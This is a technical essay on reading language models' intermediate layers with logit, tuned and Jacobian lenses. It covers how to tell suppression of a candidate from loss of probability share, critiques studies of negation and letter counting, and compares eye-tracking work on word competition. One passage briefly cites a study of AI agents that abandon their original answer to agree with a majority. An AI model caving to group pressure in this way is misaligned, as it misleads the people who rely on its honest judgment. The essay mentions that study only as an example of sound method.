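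The tuned lens doesn't always skip ahead to the final answer. When Gupta and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B whether texts were positive or negative, the lens on average ranked "positive" first up to the last layer, so it evidently could not predict the final balance of answers from the earlier states. It is more likely to skip ahead when the answer follows from adding up associations, as "Springfield" follows from "Illinois" and "capital".

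Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the internal state that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed each one from the model's state. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model also uses. But a lens that predicted Springfield from "Illinois" would pass this test too, because the model also uses "Illinois" to find Springfield.

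Gurnee and colleagues' results also bear on whether the early lead of common words comes from the model or from the lens. They found that A did almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. When they removed b, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings there as the logit lens, so its better forecasts at those layers came from b, which is the same for every prompt. If this is also true of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the common words ranked highest in those models' early layers came mostly from the lens.

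### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic announced the Jacobian lens on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, alongside the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. The method starts with a Jacobian, a table in which each entry gives the change in one number of the final state for a tiny change in one number of the state at a middle layer.

The table differs from prompt to prompt because the layers in between are not linear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They also averaged over positions, counting the effect of the state at one token on the final state there and at every later token:

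J = average of (change in the final state, here or later) / (small change in h)

Jacobian lens scores = W norm(Jh)

If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. A high score for Chicago means that, across ordinary texts, a state like this one tends to make the model write "Chicago" now or later. A word can therefore score high without being a candidate for the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens gave "orange" at a range of layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". The next token was "edly", and "orange" never competed with it.

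The same thing could happen with the prompt "The capital of the state that contains O'Hare airport is". The model may get from the airport to Chicago, from Chicago to Illinois, and from there to Springfield. Chicago would then rise and fall on the graph as a competing answer does, although it would be a step towards the right answer. The logit lens can also show such steps, as it did with "Mars", but the Jacobian lens shows more of them.

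Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that each required a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", and measured how highly each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, although its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two. On prompts that chain facts together, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

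Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, reports a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and typing-error tests gave similar results, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. Nanda thinks the lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses but expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

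The lens's readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, puts the useful range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38–92% of the depth, after which the readings show the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain few concepts of the kind the lens reads or whether the lens fails to read them. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-Lens that reads early layers more cleanly.

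Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that counts only a state's effect on the output at its own position, not at later positions. This may suit candidate curves better, because a researcher comparing two possible next words doesn't want to count support for a word that the model might write three sentences later. Nanda notes that versions of this kind are only mildly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate words, but the variant is still worth trying.

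### Why the tuned and Jacobian lenses disagree

Both lenses multiply the state by a matrix intended to bridge the remaining layers. Nanda attributes the difference between them to how researchers obtain that matrix. Training a tuned lens captures what usually follows a state containing "Illinois", including anything later layers compute from it. The Jacobian instead captures the effect of adding a very small amount of "Illinois" to the state in an arbitrary text. That amount is too small to trigger the later steps that compute the capital.

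*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result related to Stein's lemma to connect the average Jacobian to the best-fitting linear readout, which is the matrix from an ordinary linear regression. The two would be identical if internal states followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. But a concept like "Illinois" is absent from most texts and strong in a few, which is far from bell-shaped. This fits Nanda's explanation, because the average Jacobian mostly reflects texts where "Illinois" is absent, while the regression's estimate of what "Illinois" leads to comes from the few where it is strong.

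### A test on GPT-2

In an informal test on 60 prompts, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The test scored each lens by how highly it ranked the token that the model finally put first. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, whereas the logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43. The tester had fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 passages, but using 150 made little difference.

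The closest thing to a reply is in Gurnee and colleagues' paper, which reports the same weakness in Claude. Of the three lenses, theirs agreed least with the model's next-token probabilities. They regard this as a feature, because they did not design the lens to predict the output. That is reasonable for finding intermediate thoughts, but less reassuring for someone who is plotting Springfield against Chicago and wants to know which word the model is about to output.

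The reply also doesn't cover the test's other score, which measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further on. The Jacobian lens should be good at this because it measures effects on later output, but it did worse at every distance. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and unusually well suited to the logit lens, so the result may not apply to larger models. Researchers working with small models still shouldn't assume that the newest lens is best.

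### Three readings of the same state

The choice of lens can create or remove early competition, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at layer 15 of a 30-layer model, the state contains 2 units of "Illinois", 2 of "capital", 1 of "Chicago" and none of "Springfield". If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens reads only the two city directions, so Chicago leads by 1 to 0. The other lenses also count "Illinois" and "capital" toward the cities' scores. The table shows how much one unit of each component adds to each city's score.

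| One unit of | Tuned: Chicago | Tuned: Springfield | Jacobian: Chicago | Jacobian: Springfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Illinois" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "capital" | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Chicago" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the tuned lens, Chicago scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and Springfield scores 1 + 2 = 3. Under the Jacobian lens, Chicago scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and Springfield scores 1. By the last layer, all three lenses match the model's own answer, with Springfield ahead. The two candidates' curves therefore cross somewhere after layer 15 under the logit and Jacobian lenses, and a reader would take this for early competition. Under the tuned lens, Springfield may lead from layer 15 on.

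Both readings are calculated correctly. The tuned lens indicates that states like this usually lead to the answer "Springfield", and the Jacobian lens indicates that texts with such states tend to mention Chicago eventually. Two of Chicago's 3 points under the Jacobian lens come from its association with Illinois. The only direct support for Chicago is the 1 unit of "Chicago" in the state, which affects the answer only if later layers use it.

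### How a lens differs from the link in eye tracking

A lens ends with a softmax, like the choice rule for eye movements. TRACE gave Allopenna and colleagues a separate activation for each word, but a lens must first extract each candidate's strength from a vector that also contains a lot of other information. Most of the failures described above arise in this extra step.

Researchers can check a lens at the last layer by comparing its readings with the model's actual scores. At an earlier layer, they can change the model's internal state at that layer and see whether the output changes as the lens predicts.

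### Testing a lens before using it

The researcher should choose the lenses and layers before looking at the curves for the main prompts. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, is a good example. It used both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to look for the fact behind an agent's original answer. It fixed the range of layers in advance and left out the last layer, where the two lenses are identical. It also counted how often an unrelated control appeared among the top 100 tokens and subtracted that count from the count for the fact.

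The Hugging Face page *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for specific models, which saves the work of fitting one. A lens should match the exact version of the model. *Silent Dissent* fitted a new lens for Gemma because the published one came from the version before instruction training. But a mismatch is not always serious. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

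It is sensible to use at least two lenses because they err in different ways. Hu and colleagues found that the logit and tuned lenses predicted human responses about equally well, so they concentrated on the simpler logit lens. But Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the choice of lens changed which layers best matched a brain response. If Chicago leads early under both the logit and tuned lenses, the lead is unlikely to come only from the logit lens's missing correction. If Chicago leads only under the Jacobian lens, association is a likely explanation, and the version of that lens restricted to the current position can help test this explanation.

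Calibrating a lens starts with checking the code. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit and Jacobian lenses both return the model's own output at the last layer, so any difference there is a bug. At earlier layers, the researcher can compare each city's average probability through the lens on ordinary text with its average in the final output. If Chicago averages 0.004% through the lens at layer 20 and 0.001% in the final output, the lens overrates Chicago about fourfold, or by 1.4 logits. A lead of 1 logit over Springfield then means little unless the lens overrates Springfield too. The Jacobian lens will often fail this check because it isn't meant to match the output. A fairer test for it is whether it finds intermediate words the researcher already knows, on questions the model can answer.

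Control prompts can expose other problems. If Chicago leads Springfield by as much after "The opposite of hot is" as after "The capital of Illinois is", the lead has nothing to do with Illinois. Shuffling the words of the original prompt keeps "capital" and "Illinois" but destroys the question. If the tuned lens still ranks Springfield first in the middle layers while the model's own output does not, the lens is probably adding up associations with the individual words.

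Researchers can also shuffle the pairing by scoring each prompt's lens reading against another prompt's answer. If a lens scores equally well this way, its readings aren't specific to the prompt. This check would have caught an error that the GPT-2 tester found by inspecting the tokens. Setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero seemed to make the Jacobian lens score best at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler, such as commas. Common tokens are so often the right answer that always predicting them earns a good score.

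The control prompts should differ from the main ones as little as possible, because even a pair of curves carries a lot of unrelated information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked vision-language models whether an object was in a picture and recorded the tuned lens scores for "Yes" and "No" at each layer. Using only those scores, simple classifiers could recover much of the information about the picture's features that the full internal state contains, including some features that the question did not mention. Two prompts could therefore produce different curves for Springfield and Chicago because of some detail that has nothing to do with either city.

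Layers that fail these checks should be left off the graph. Joining the points on either side of the gap with a line would suggest a steady change that nobody measured. With the Jacobian lens, this will often mean leaving out the first third of the network. The gap should not count as evidence that competition began late.

Finally, the researcher should check that the lens's direction for Chicago affects the output. Adding a small vector in that direction to the state at layer 20 should raise Chicago's final logit relative to neutral tokens, and should raise it more than a random vector of the same length does. The Jacobian lens should pass this test on ordinary text almost by construction, so the test needs to use the city prompts. Even then, passing shows only that the model can respond to the direction, not that it was using the Chicago signal already in the state.

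Removing a candidate's direction tests more directly whether its early lead affects the answer. Belrose and colleagues removed a direction by replacing the state's component along it with the average over ordinary text, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped one word's component for another's, a stronger intervention that involves two candidates at once. If Chicago leads at layer 20 but replacing its component there with the average leaves the final logits of both cities unchanged, that early lead probably did not affect the answer.

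## Telling suppression apart from loss of share

Suppose a lens gives three tokens logits of 2, 2 and 0 at one layer and 4, 2 and 0 at the next. The second token's logit is unchanged, but its probability falls from 0.47 to 0.12 because the first token's logit rose. On a graph of the probabilities, the second token's curve drops steeply while the first token's climbs, and a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the layer suppressed the second token.

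A set of neutral tokens lets a researcher split any such fall into two parts. For a candidate c at any layer,

log P(c) = (logit of c − average logit of the neutral tokens) + average log P of the neutral tokens

The equation follows exactly from softmax. The bracketed term is the candidate's margin over the neutral tokens, which falls if something pushes the candidate down. The last term falls if other words take probability from everything else. In the example, log P(c) falls by 1.38. With the third token as the neutral one, the margin stays at 2, so the whole fall is loss of share.

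### Why a falling logit can mislead

Raw logits have no fixed zero, so plotting them doesn't solve the problem. The margin avoids this as long as the neutral tokens are well chosen.

Twenty ordinary words about as common as the candidates make a better reference than the average of the whole vocabulary. The whole-vocabulary average is convenient, and Lad and colleagues in effect used it when they centred the unembedding (subtracted the average token vector from each token's vector). But many of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are rare names or fragments of words. If a block lowers the scores of rare fragments in general, Chicago will seem to rise against that average.

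The margin can still mislead because the model divides the final state by its size before the unembedding, and a lens does the same at each layer. Suppose Chicago's margin is 4 and Springfield's is 3. A block then adds a large vector unrelated to either city or the neutral tokens, which makes the state 25% longer. After rescaling, the margins are 3.2 and 2.4. Chicago's margin over the neutral tokens has dropped by 0.8, although the block added nothing for or against Chicago.

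This shrinkage is most likely late in the network, where researchers also most often report suppression. Lad and colleagues found that the output of feed-forward blocks was largest in the final layers in all 11 models they measured. Rescaling shrinks every margin in the same proportion, as a higher temperature would, whereas suppression lowers some candidates more than others. To separate the two, a researcher can divide the state at every layer by the size of the final state. The block in the example then contributes nothing to Chicago, and the researcher can report the shrinkage separately.

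### Dividing a margin among the model's parts

Once the scale is fixed, the researcher can calculate how much each part of the model adds to a candidate's margin. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final state as the token's initial vector plus the output of every attention block and every feed-forward block. If o is the output of one part, its contribution to Chicago's margin is

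contribution = (w(Chicago) − average w of the neutral tokens) · o / s

Here w is a token's vector in the unembedding, including the fixed weights that the model applies when it rescales, and s is the size of the final state. The dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all the parts and the initial vector add up to Chicago's final margin, apart from any constant terms in the model.

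The same formula works for smaller parts, since each block's output is itself a sum. An attention block adds together the outputs of its heads, each of which brings in information from earlier positions in its own way. A feed-forward block adds together the outputs of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector v, and its activation m on a given prompt determines how much of v it adds:

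neuron's contribution = m × (w(Chicago) − average w of the neutral tokens) · v / s

Only m and s depend on the prompt, so each neuron raises one fixed set of tokens and lowers another. A negative activation swaps the two sets.

The table shows invented contributions from three parts of a model.

| Part | Chicago | Springfield | Neutral average | Chicago's margin | Springfield's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
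| Attention, layer 24 | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 26 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, layer 28 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | 0 |

The attention block promotes Springfield without suppressing Chicago. The feed-forward block in layer 26 lowers Chicago's raw logit but does not change any probability. Only the block in layer 28 suppresses Chicago. Many studies instead measure each part's effect on the Springfield logit minus the Chicago logit, which is 3, 0 and 2 for the three parts. That measure correctly identifies the two parts that favour Springfield, but it does not show that one promotes Springfield and the other suppresses Chicago.

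If Chicago's margin was 4 before these layers, Springfield's was 3, and the only other token is a neutral one, Chicago's probability falls from 72% to 1.8%. Its log-probability falls by 3.69, of which suppression accounts for 2 and loss of share for 1.69.

A negative contribution alone is weak evidence of suppression. The smallest GPT-2 has nearly 37,000 neurons, and many of them will slightly lower any given token on any given prompt. Before calling a part a suppressor of Chicago, a researcher should check that it lowers Chicago's margin on prompts that weren't used to select the part, and that it does so more after "The capital of Illinois is" than after "The capital of Texas is", where Chicago is not a serious competitor. Zhou and colleagues make this kind of comparison by subtracting a part's contribution on one prompt from its contribution on another. A part that lowers Chicago equally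 on every prompt is biased against the word regardless of the question, and one that lowers Houston as much as Chicago suppresses cities in general.

The formula counts only a part's direct effect on the output. Later layers may also respond to what the part adds, so the researcher needs to replace the part's output with its average value over ordinary text, then run the rest of the model. If the part suppresses Chicago, Chicago's final margin should rise. If the margin doesn't rise, the part may still be a suppressor, with later layers compensating for its removal, but the researcher hasn't shown that it affects the answer.

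### Feed-forward blocks: promotion first, suppression late

Early evidence suggested that feed-forward blocks mostly promote candidate tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They ran 2,000 sentences through each model and looked at events where a feed-forward block either moved the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stayed, or pushed the leading token out of first place. For each event, they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs in that block and calculated how much each raised or lowered that token's score.

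| Model and event | Highest of the ten | Average | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, token takes first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Tokens that took first place had strong support from a few neurons. Tokens that lost first place had an average score near zero, so Geva and colleagues concluded that the blocks do not eliminate them directly. Other tokens overtake them, which is the same kind of process as loss of share.

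The study left out attention blocks and counted only ten of the 4,096 neurons in each GPT-2 block. It also used raw scores without comparing them to those of neutral tokens, which matters most for the average of 0.1. The ten neurons suppressed the displaced token if they raised neutral tokens by 0.5 on average, but promoted it if they lowered neutral tokens by 0.5, even though it still lost first place.

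Even in these data, some of the largest neurons sharply lowered the leading token's score in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM. Geva and colleagues traced these extreme reductions to small groups of neurons, under 2% of the total, that were active mostly when the text was very short or the next token was easy to guess.

In the same paper, Geva and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Blocking a list of banned words by setting their logits to minus infinity reduced it only to 46.9%. Promoting alternatives thus worked better than blocking words, though the ten neurons may also have lowered the logits of some toxic words directly, since every neuron lowers some logits.

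Lad and colleagues looked at the neurons' weights instead of their activity, calculating how each neuron's output vector affects every token in the vocabulary. Most neurons affect all tokens weakly. Prediction neurons strongly raise a small group of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower one. In 11 models, prediction neurons appeared from about the middle of the network and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons then outnumbered them and were densest in the final layers. In some layers of Microsoft's Phi models, close to 25% of the neurons were suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

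This method compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary, so it has a built-in reference. But it shows only what a neuron would do if it were active. A layer could contain many suppression neurons that are inactive on the prompt about Illinois, or that lower the scores of punctuation tokens but not those of cities. Lad and colleagues suggest several functions for suppression neurons, such as removing invalid tokens or moderating the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the lens's predictions became less certain in the last layers, which fits the second suggestion. A neuron that reduces the leading answer's margin from 8 to 6 is suppressing that answer, but the model will usually still output it.

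What a neuron responds to matters as much as what it lowers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it adds in 12 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of what they detected, while those in later layers tended to remove it. For example, a late neuron might detect that the model is about to predict "review" and then lower that word's score.

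A neuron like that lowers a candidate because the candidate itself is strong. Decay has the same effect in TRACE, whether or not the word has a rival. But neurons in most current models detect two directions and multiply the results, so their effect on a candidate can depend on a second condition. A neuron might remove "review" only when the model also predicts a verb, which would be closer to elimination by context. If the second direction represented a rival word, the neuron would be a mechanism for inhibition. Gerstner and Schütze's results come from the weights alone, so they don't show how often neurons behave in any of these ways on real prompts.

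### Negation: promoting an alternative or suppressing the original

Negation is a natural place to look for suppression. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animal names in general and then suppress "frog". Or it could represent what "not an amphibian" means and promote words that fit, such as "dog". Zhou and colleagues tested for both with 648 prompts, consisting of 162 questions in four wordings each.

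They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention block in layers 10 to 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last position of the prompt. They then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check whether any of the ten highest-scoring tokens was related to the negated phrase. For more than 80% of the prompts, at least one token was related in at least one layer. For a prompt containing "not gas", for instance, the attention output promoted "solid". They used the same method on the lowest-scoring tokens and found words related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in more than 30% of prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Disabling the attention blocks around that layer sharply reduced Llama's accuracy on negated prompts, so the blocks seem to matter for negation.

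Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both methods but relies more on promotion. The two percentages only weakly support the claim that it relies more on promotion. The judge saw ten tokens from each of nine layers, which gave it 90 chances to find a match for every prompt, and the researchers did not test how often it would find one by accident. Accidental matches are also more likely for promotion, since far more words fit "not an amphibian" than "amphibian". The judge's instructions even listed "Remaining" as an example of evidence for "not biodegradable", on the grounds that such things don't decompose.

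The 30% figure, however, may be too low, because a block could reduce the margin of "frog" by 2 without putting it among the ten lowest tokens in the vocabulary. Calculating the contributions to "frog" and "dog", each relative to neutral tokens, would allow a fair comparison of the two effects. A closer look at later feed-forward blocks does support promotion. In 8 of about 20 prompts, the researchers found interpretable components that promoted suitable words, such as "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. The words those components lowered mostly made no sense as a group.

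The six models in the study preferred the right answer on only 45–58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of the positive ones. But adding "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from earlier in the prompt. When this block started at the best layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 45.2% to 65.9%.

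They attribute the errors to late attention heads that promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian". This is plausible, but accuracy here depends only on whether "dog" scores higher than "frog". Disabling the heads could have helped by lowering "frog" or by raising "dog". If it raised "dog", the heads had been suppressing the right answer. Measuring each word's margin with and without the heads would show which happened.

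### Do late layers suppress correct letter counts?

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the much bolder claim that models have the right letter count internally but that components in the last layers suppress it. They tested 12 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with 1, 2 and 3 equally common as right answers. The models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B gave each number about equally often regardless of the word.

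Their main measure of suppression is a probability gap:

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct count)

They used the logit lens to plot this gap for about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, and the gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward block added about 4 percentage points to the gap, the last attention block added 9, and the last feed-forward block added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.

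A growing gap was almost inevitable with this selection of prompts. The model's answer is its most probable token, so when that answer is wrong, the final gap must be positive. If neither number has much probability in the early layers, the gap starts near zero and must grow in later layers. The plot can show where the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, but the gap would rise even in a model with no suppression.

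The gap can also grow while the correct count becomes more likely. Suppose the wrong count goes from 15% to 60% and the correct one from 10% to 30%, while all other tokens together drop from 75% to 10%. The gap grows from 5 points to 30, but the correct count's probability triples and its logit rises by about 3.1 relative to the other tokens. The layer has therefore promoted both counts, the wrong one more than the correct one.

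Datta and colleagues use the gap as a proxy for suppression, though they acknowledge that it combines increases in wrong answers with decreases in the right one. One of their results suggests that the increases may be the larger part. They report that Qwen's last layer raised the probability of its habitual answer by about 30 points, while the two blocks in that layer widened the gap by about 17. If both numbers refer to the same prompts and the same quantity, the probability of the correct count also rose by about 13 points in the layer that supposedly suppressed it.

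The last layer may also widen the gap without responding to which count is correct. Qwen nearly always answers 1, so the correct count on the prompts it gets wrong is nearly always 2 or 3. A last layer that favoured 1 on every prompt would therefore widen the gap on all of the prompts it gets wrong. A test for suppression of the correct count would compare the last layer's contribution to "2" when the answer is 2 with its contribution when the answer is 1 or 3. If the contribution is equally negative in both cases, the layer has a general bias against "2". The layer works against the correct answer only if its contribution to "2" is more negative when the answer is 2.

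#### What patching adds

Patching can provide better evidence than lens curves. Datta and colleagues paired each prompt with an altered version that had a different answer, for example by replacing "apple" with "ada". They copied the output of one component from the original run into the altered run and measured how far this restored the original preference:

restoration = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

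Each term is the logit of the original prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the other two counts. If this difference is 2 in the original run, −1 in the altered run and −1.3 after patching, restoration is −0.3 / 3, or −10%. It is negative because the component's output from the original run pushed the model away from the original answer.

One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration of about −10% to −15%. This is evidence that a component can work against the answer the rest of the model favours. It doesn't show suppression, because restoration is measured relative to the other two counts. The head may have lowered the correct count or raised the others.

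The experiment also used the wrong prompts for explaining the errors. The researchers patched only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count over the average of the other two in the original run, but their lens curves came only from prompts the model got wrong. On the patched prompts, the head worked against the correct count, but not strongly enough to reverse the model's preference for it. The experiment doesn't show whether the head causes the errors on other prompts.

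They also weighted each score by its own size when averaging, which makes occasional large effects look typical. Suppose a head has a restoration of +5% in six cases and −40% in one. The ordinary average is about −1%, but the weighted average is −21%, so a head that usually helps a little would appear strongly harmful. And the negative result they highlight concerns an attention head, so it does little to confirm the lens evidence against the feed-forward blocks.

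#### Whether the model had reached the answer

The claim that the model suppresses the right answer depends on the model having had that answer. Datta and colleagues support this with probes, simple classifiers trained to recover the count from the model's internal state. For each letter, they trained a probe on some words and tested it on others. Probes applied to the last token of the word were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model went on to give the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower but still well above chance at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

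These results show that the state contains enough information to work out the count, but not that the model worked it out. If the state represents the spelling of "apple", a trained classifier could count the two p's itself. Probes on single tokens were over 90% accurate in the first layers, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that they were picking up spelling stored with each token. One way to check is to ask the model about the a's in "apple" and test whether a probe can still recover the number of p's. If it can, the probe isn't specifically finding an answer to the question.

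Information that can be decoded from a model's internal state may have little effect on its answer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between sooner and later rewards. They could read the model's preference from its internal state with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. Adding a vector to the state to push the model towards the long-term option worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the relative odds of that option by as much as 3.4, and was much less effective at layer 26. Part of the difference may come from rescaling, since a vector of fixed length has less influence on a larger state. But the layer where a probe reads a preference best is not a reliable guide to where changing the state changes the choice.

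The same model also failed to use information it had. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The model's internal state distinguished deadlines ranging from seconds to centuries. Yet with a two-year deadline, which only the six-month option could meet, swapping the order of the options changed the model's choice every time.

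Letter counting could fail in the same way. The model could have the spelling available but never convert it into support for a particular number, leaving the last layers to supply a default answer. Or it could form some support for the right count and then promote "1" even more strongly. Suppression is a third possibility. Datta and colleagues' evidence doesn't distinguish it from the other two, so it doesn't support their conclusion that suppression determines the models' final answers as much as promotion does. Measuring the counts' margins over neutral tokens on the wrongly answered prompts would help separate the three. In the first case, the correct count's margin never rises above that of an implausible count such as 7. In the second, it rises and stays up. In the third, it rises and then identifiable components lower it.

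### Elimination, inhibition or normalisation

Of the human accounts, normalisation explains the most with the fewest assumptions. Softmax lowers a word's probability whenever its rivals gain support, as the neighbourhood model and Shortlist B do. This is enough to explain why the tokens in Geva and colleagues' study lost first place, and it could also explain the widening gap in letter counting. A researcher should therefore assume loss of share until a fall in the margin shows otherwise.

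Where there is good reason to suspect suppression, it looks more like elimination by context than inhibition by a competing answer. When attention lowers support for "Europeans" after "not in Europe", the cause is probably the phrase in the prompt, much as a mismatch with the sentence removed a word from the cohort in Marslen-Wilson and Welsh's 1978 model. Their model removed the word entirely, whereas "frog" loses only some support after "not an amphibian" and often still comes first. Late neurons that remove what they detect don't fit elimination or inhibition well and are more like decay in TRACE.

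None of these experiments gives direct evidence of inhibition, because none changed one candidate alone and measured the other's margin. Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt or disabled attention, which affects both candidates at once. The model may raise "solid" and lower "gas" in response to "not gas", without either word affecting the other.

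## Testing whether one candidate holds another back

To show that Chicago inhibits Springfield, a researcher has to strengthen Chicago without changing Springfield's own support, then see whether Springfield weakens. Psychologists can't adjust the strength of a word in a listener's mind, but they have come close by editing recordings.

### Splicing two words together

Speakers prepare each sound while still producing the one before it, so the vowel of "neck" carries traces of the "k". If an experimenter joins the "ne" of "neck" to the final "t" of "net", people hear "net", but the sound favours "neck" until the "t" arrives.

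Dahan, Magnuson and colleagues (2000), in *Tracking the time course of subcategorical mismatches on lexical access*, used this to strengthen a competitor. They made three recordings of each target word. For "net", the end always came from "net", while the beginning came from another recording of "net", from "neck", or from the nonword "nep". Magnuson, Dahan and Tanenhaus (2001), in *On the Interpretation of Computational Models*, describe the recordings more fully, reporting that there were 15 such sets and that the cut was at the end of the vowel. The "neck" and "nep" versions both contain misleading cues, but only the "neck" version supports a rival word. The two should cause similar delays if recognition depends only on how well the sound fits "net", but the "neck" version should cause a longer delay if active words inhibit each other.

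Participants saw four pictures and followed instructions such as "click on the net" while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. When one picture was a neck, looks to the net rose fastest for the ordinary recording, more slowly for the "nep" version and most slowly for the "neck" version. Looks to the neck followed the opposite order.

The "neck" version still caused the longest delay when three unrelated pictures accompanied the net. The two accounts differ slightly about "nep". The 2000 abstract reports that the results closely matched a prediction of no delay for "nep" in this condition, while the 2001 paper places it between the other two versions.

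The researchers read the results as evidence that active words inhibit each other. TRACE, which has inhibitory links between words, produced the same order of delays, and a TRACE-style model fitted listeners' looks significantly worse without competition between words. Even with competition the fit was imperfect, because listeners looked more at the neck than at the net for a while, whereas in TRACE "neck" never overtook "net".

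### Why button presses gave a different answer

The experiment was a response to a 1994 study by William Marslen-Wilson and Paul Warren, who had found no such difference. They played people words such as "job" with the beginning spliced in from "jog" or from the non-word "jod", and asked whether each was a real word. Both beginnings slowed people down, but the one from "jog" slowed them no more than the one from "jod". Marslen-Wilson and Warren concluded that words do not inhibit each other, and preferred models in which mismatching sound directly lowers a candidate's activation.

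McQueen, Norris and Cutler (1999), in *Lexical influence in phonetic decision-making*, also found similar results for words spliced with other words and with non-words. In their Dutch experiment, average response times were 340 milliseconds for ordinary words, 478 when the beginning came from another word and 470 when it came from a non-word. They suggested that competition between "jog" and "job" ends before "job" becomes active enough to trigger a response. Dahan and colleagues object that McQueen and colleagues' simulation works only if the threshold for responding lies in a very narrow range.

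Magnuson and colleagues offer another explanation. People press "yes" if they hear any word, so a strongly active "jog" can trigger a correct response before "job" is recognised. These early responses would offset the delay "jog" causes in recognising "job". To test this, they simulated decisions from the eye-movement curves, allowing either word to trigger a "yes". With a suitable threshold, the predicted times were 274, 449 and 442 milliseconds, and the differences between them were close to those in the Dutch data.

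Norris, McQueen and Cutler replied that a mixture of early and late responses should produce two peaks in the response times, which they had not seen. Magnuson and colleagues pointed out that two overlapping groups should spread the times more widely but need not form two peaks. In the Dutch data, the standard deviation was 201 milliseconds when the beginning came from another word and 168 when it came from a non-word, a significant difference. This supports Magnuson and colleagues' account and means the equal average times are not good evidence against inhibition.

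### Could a model without inhibition produce the same looks?

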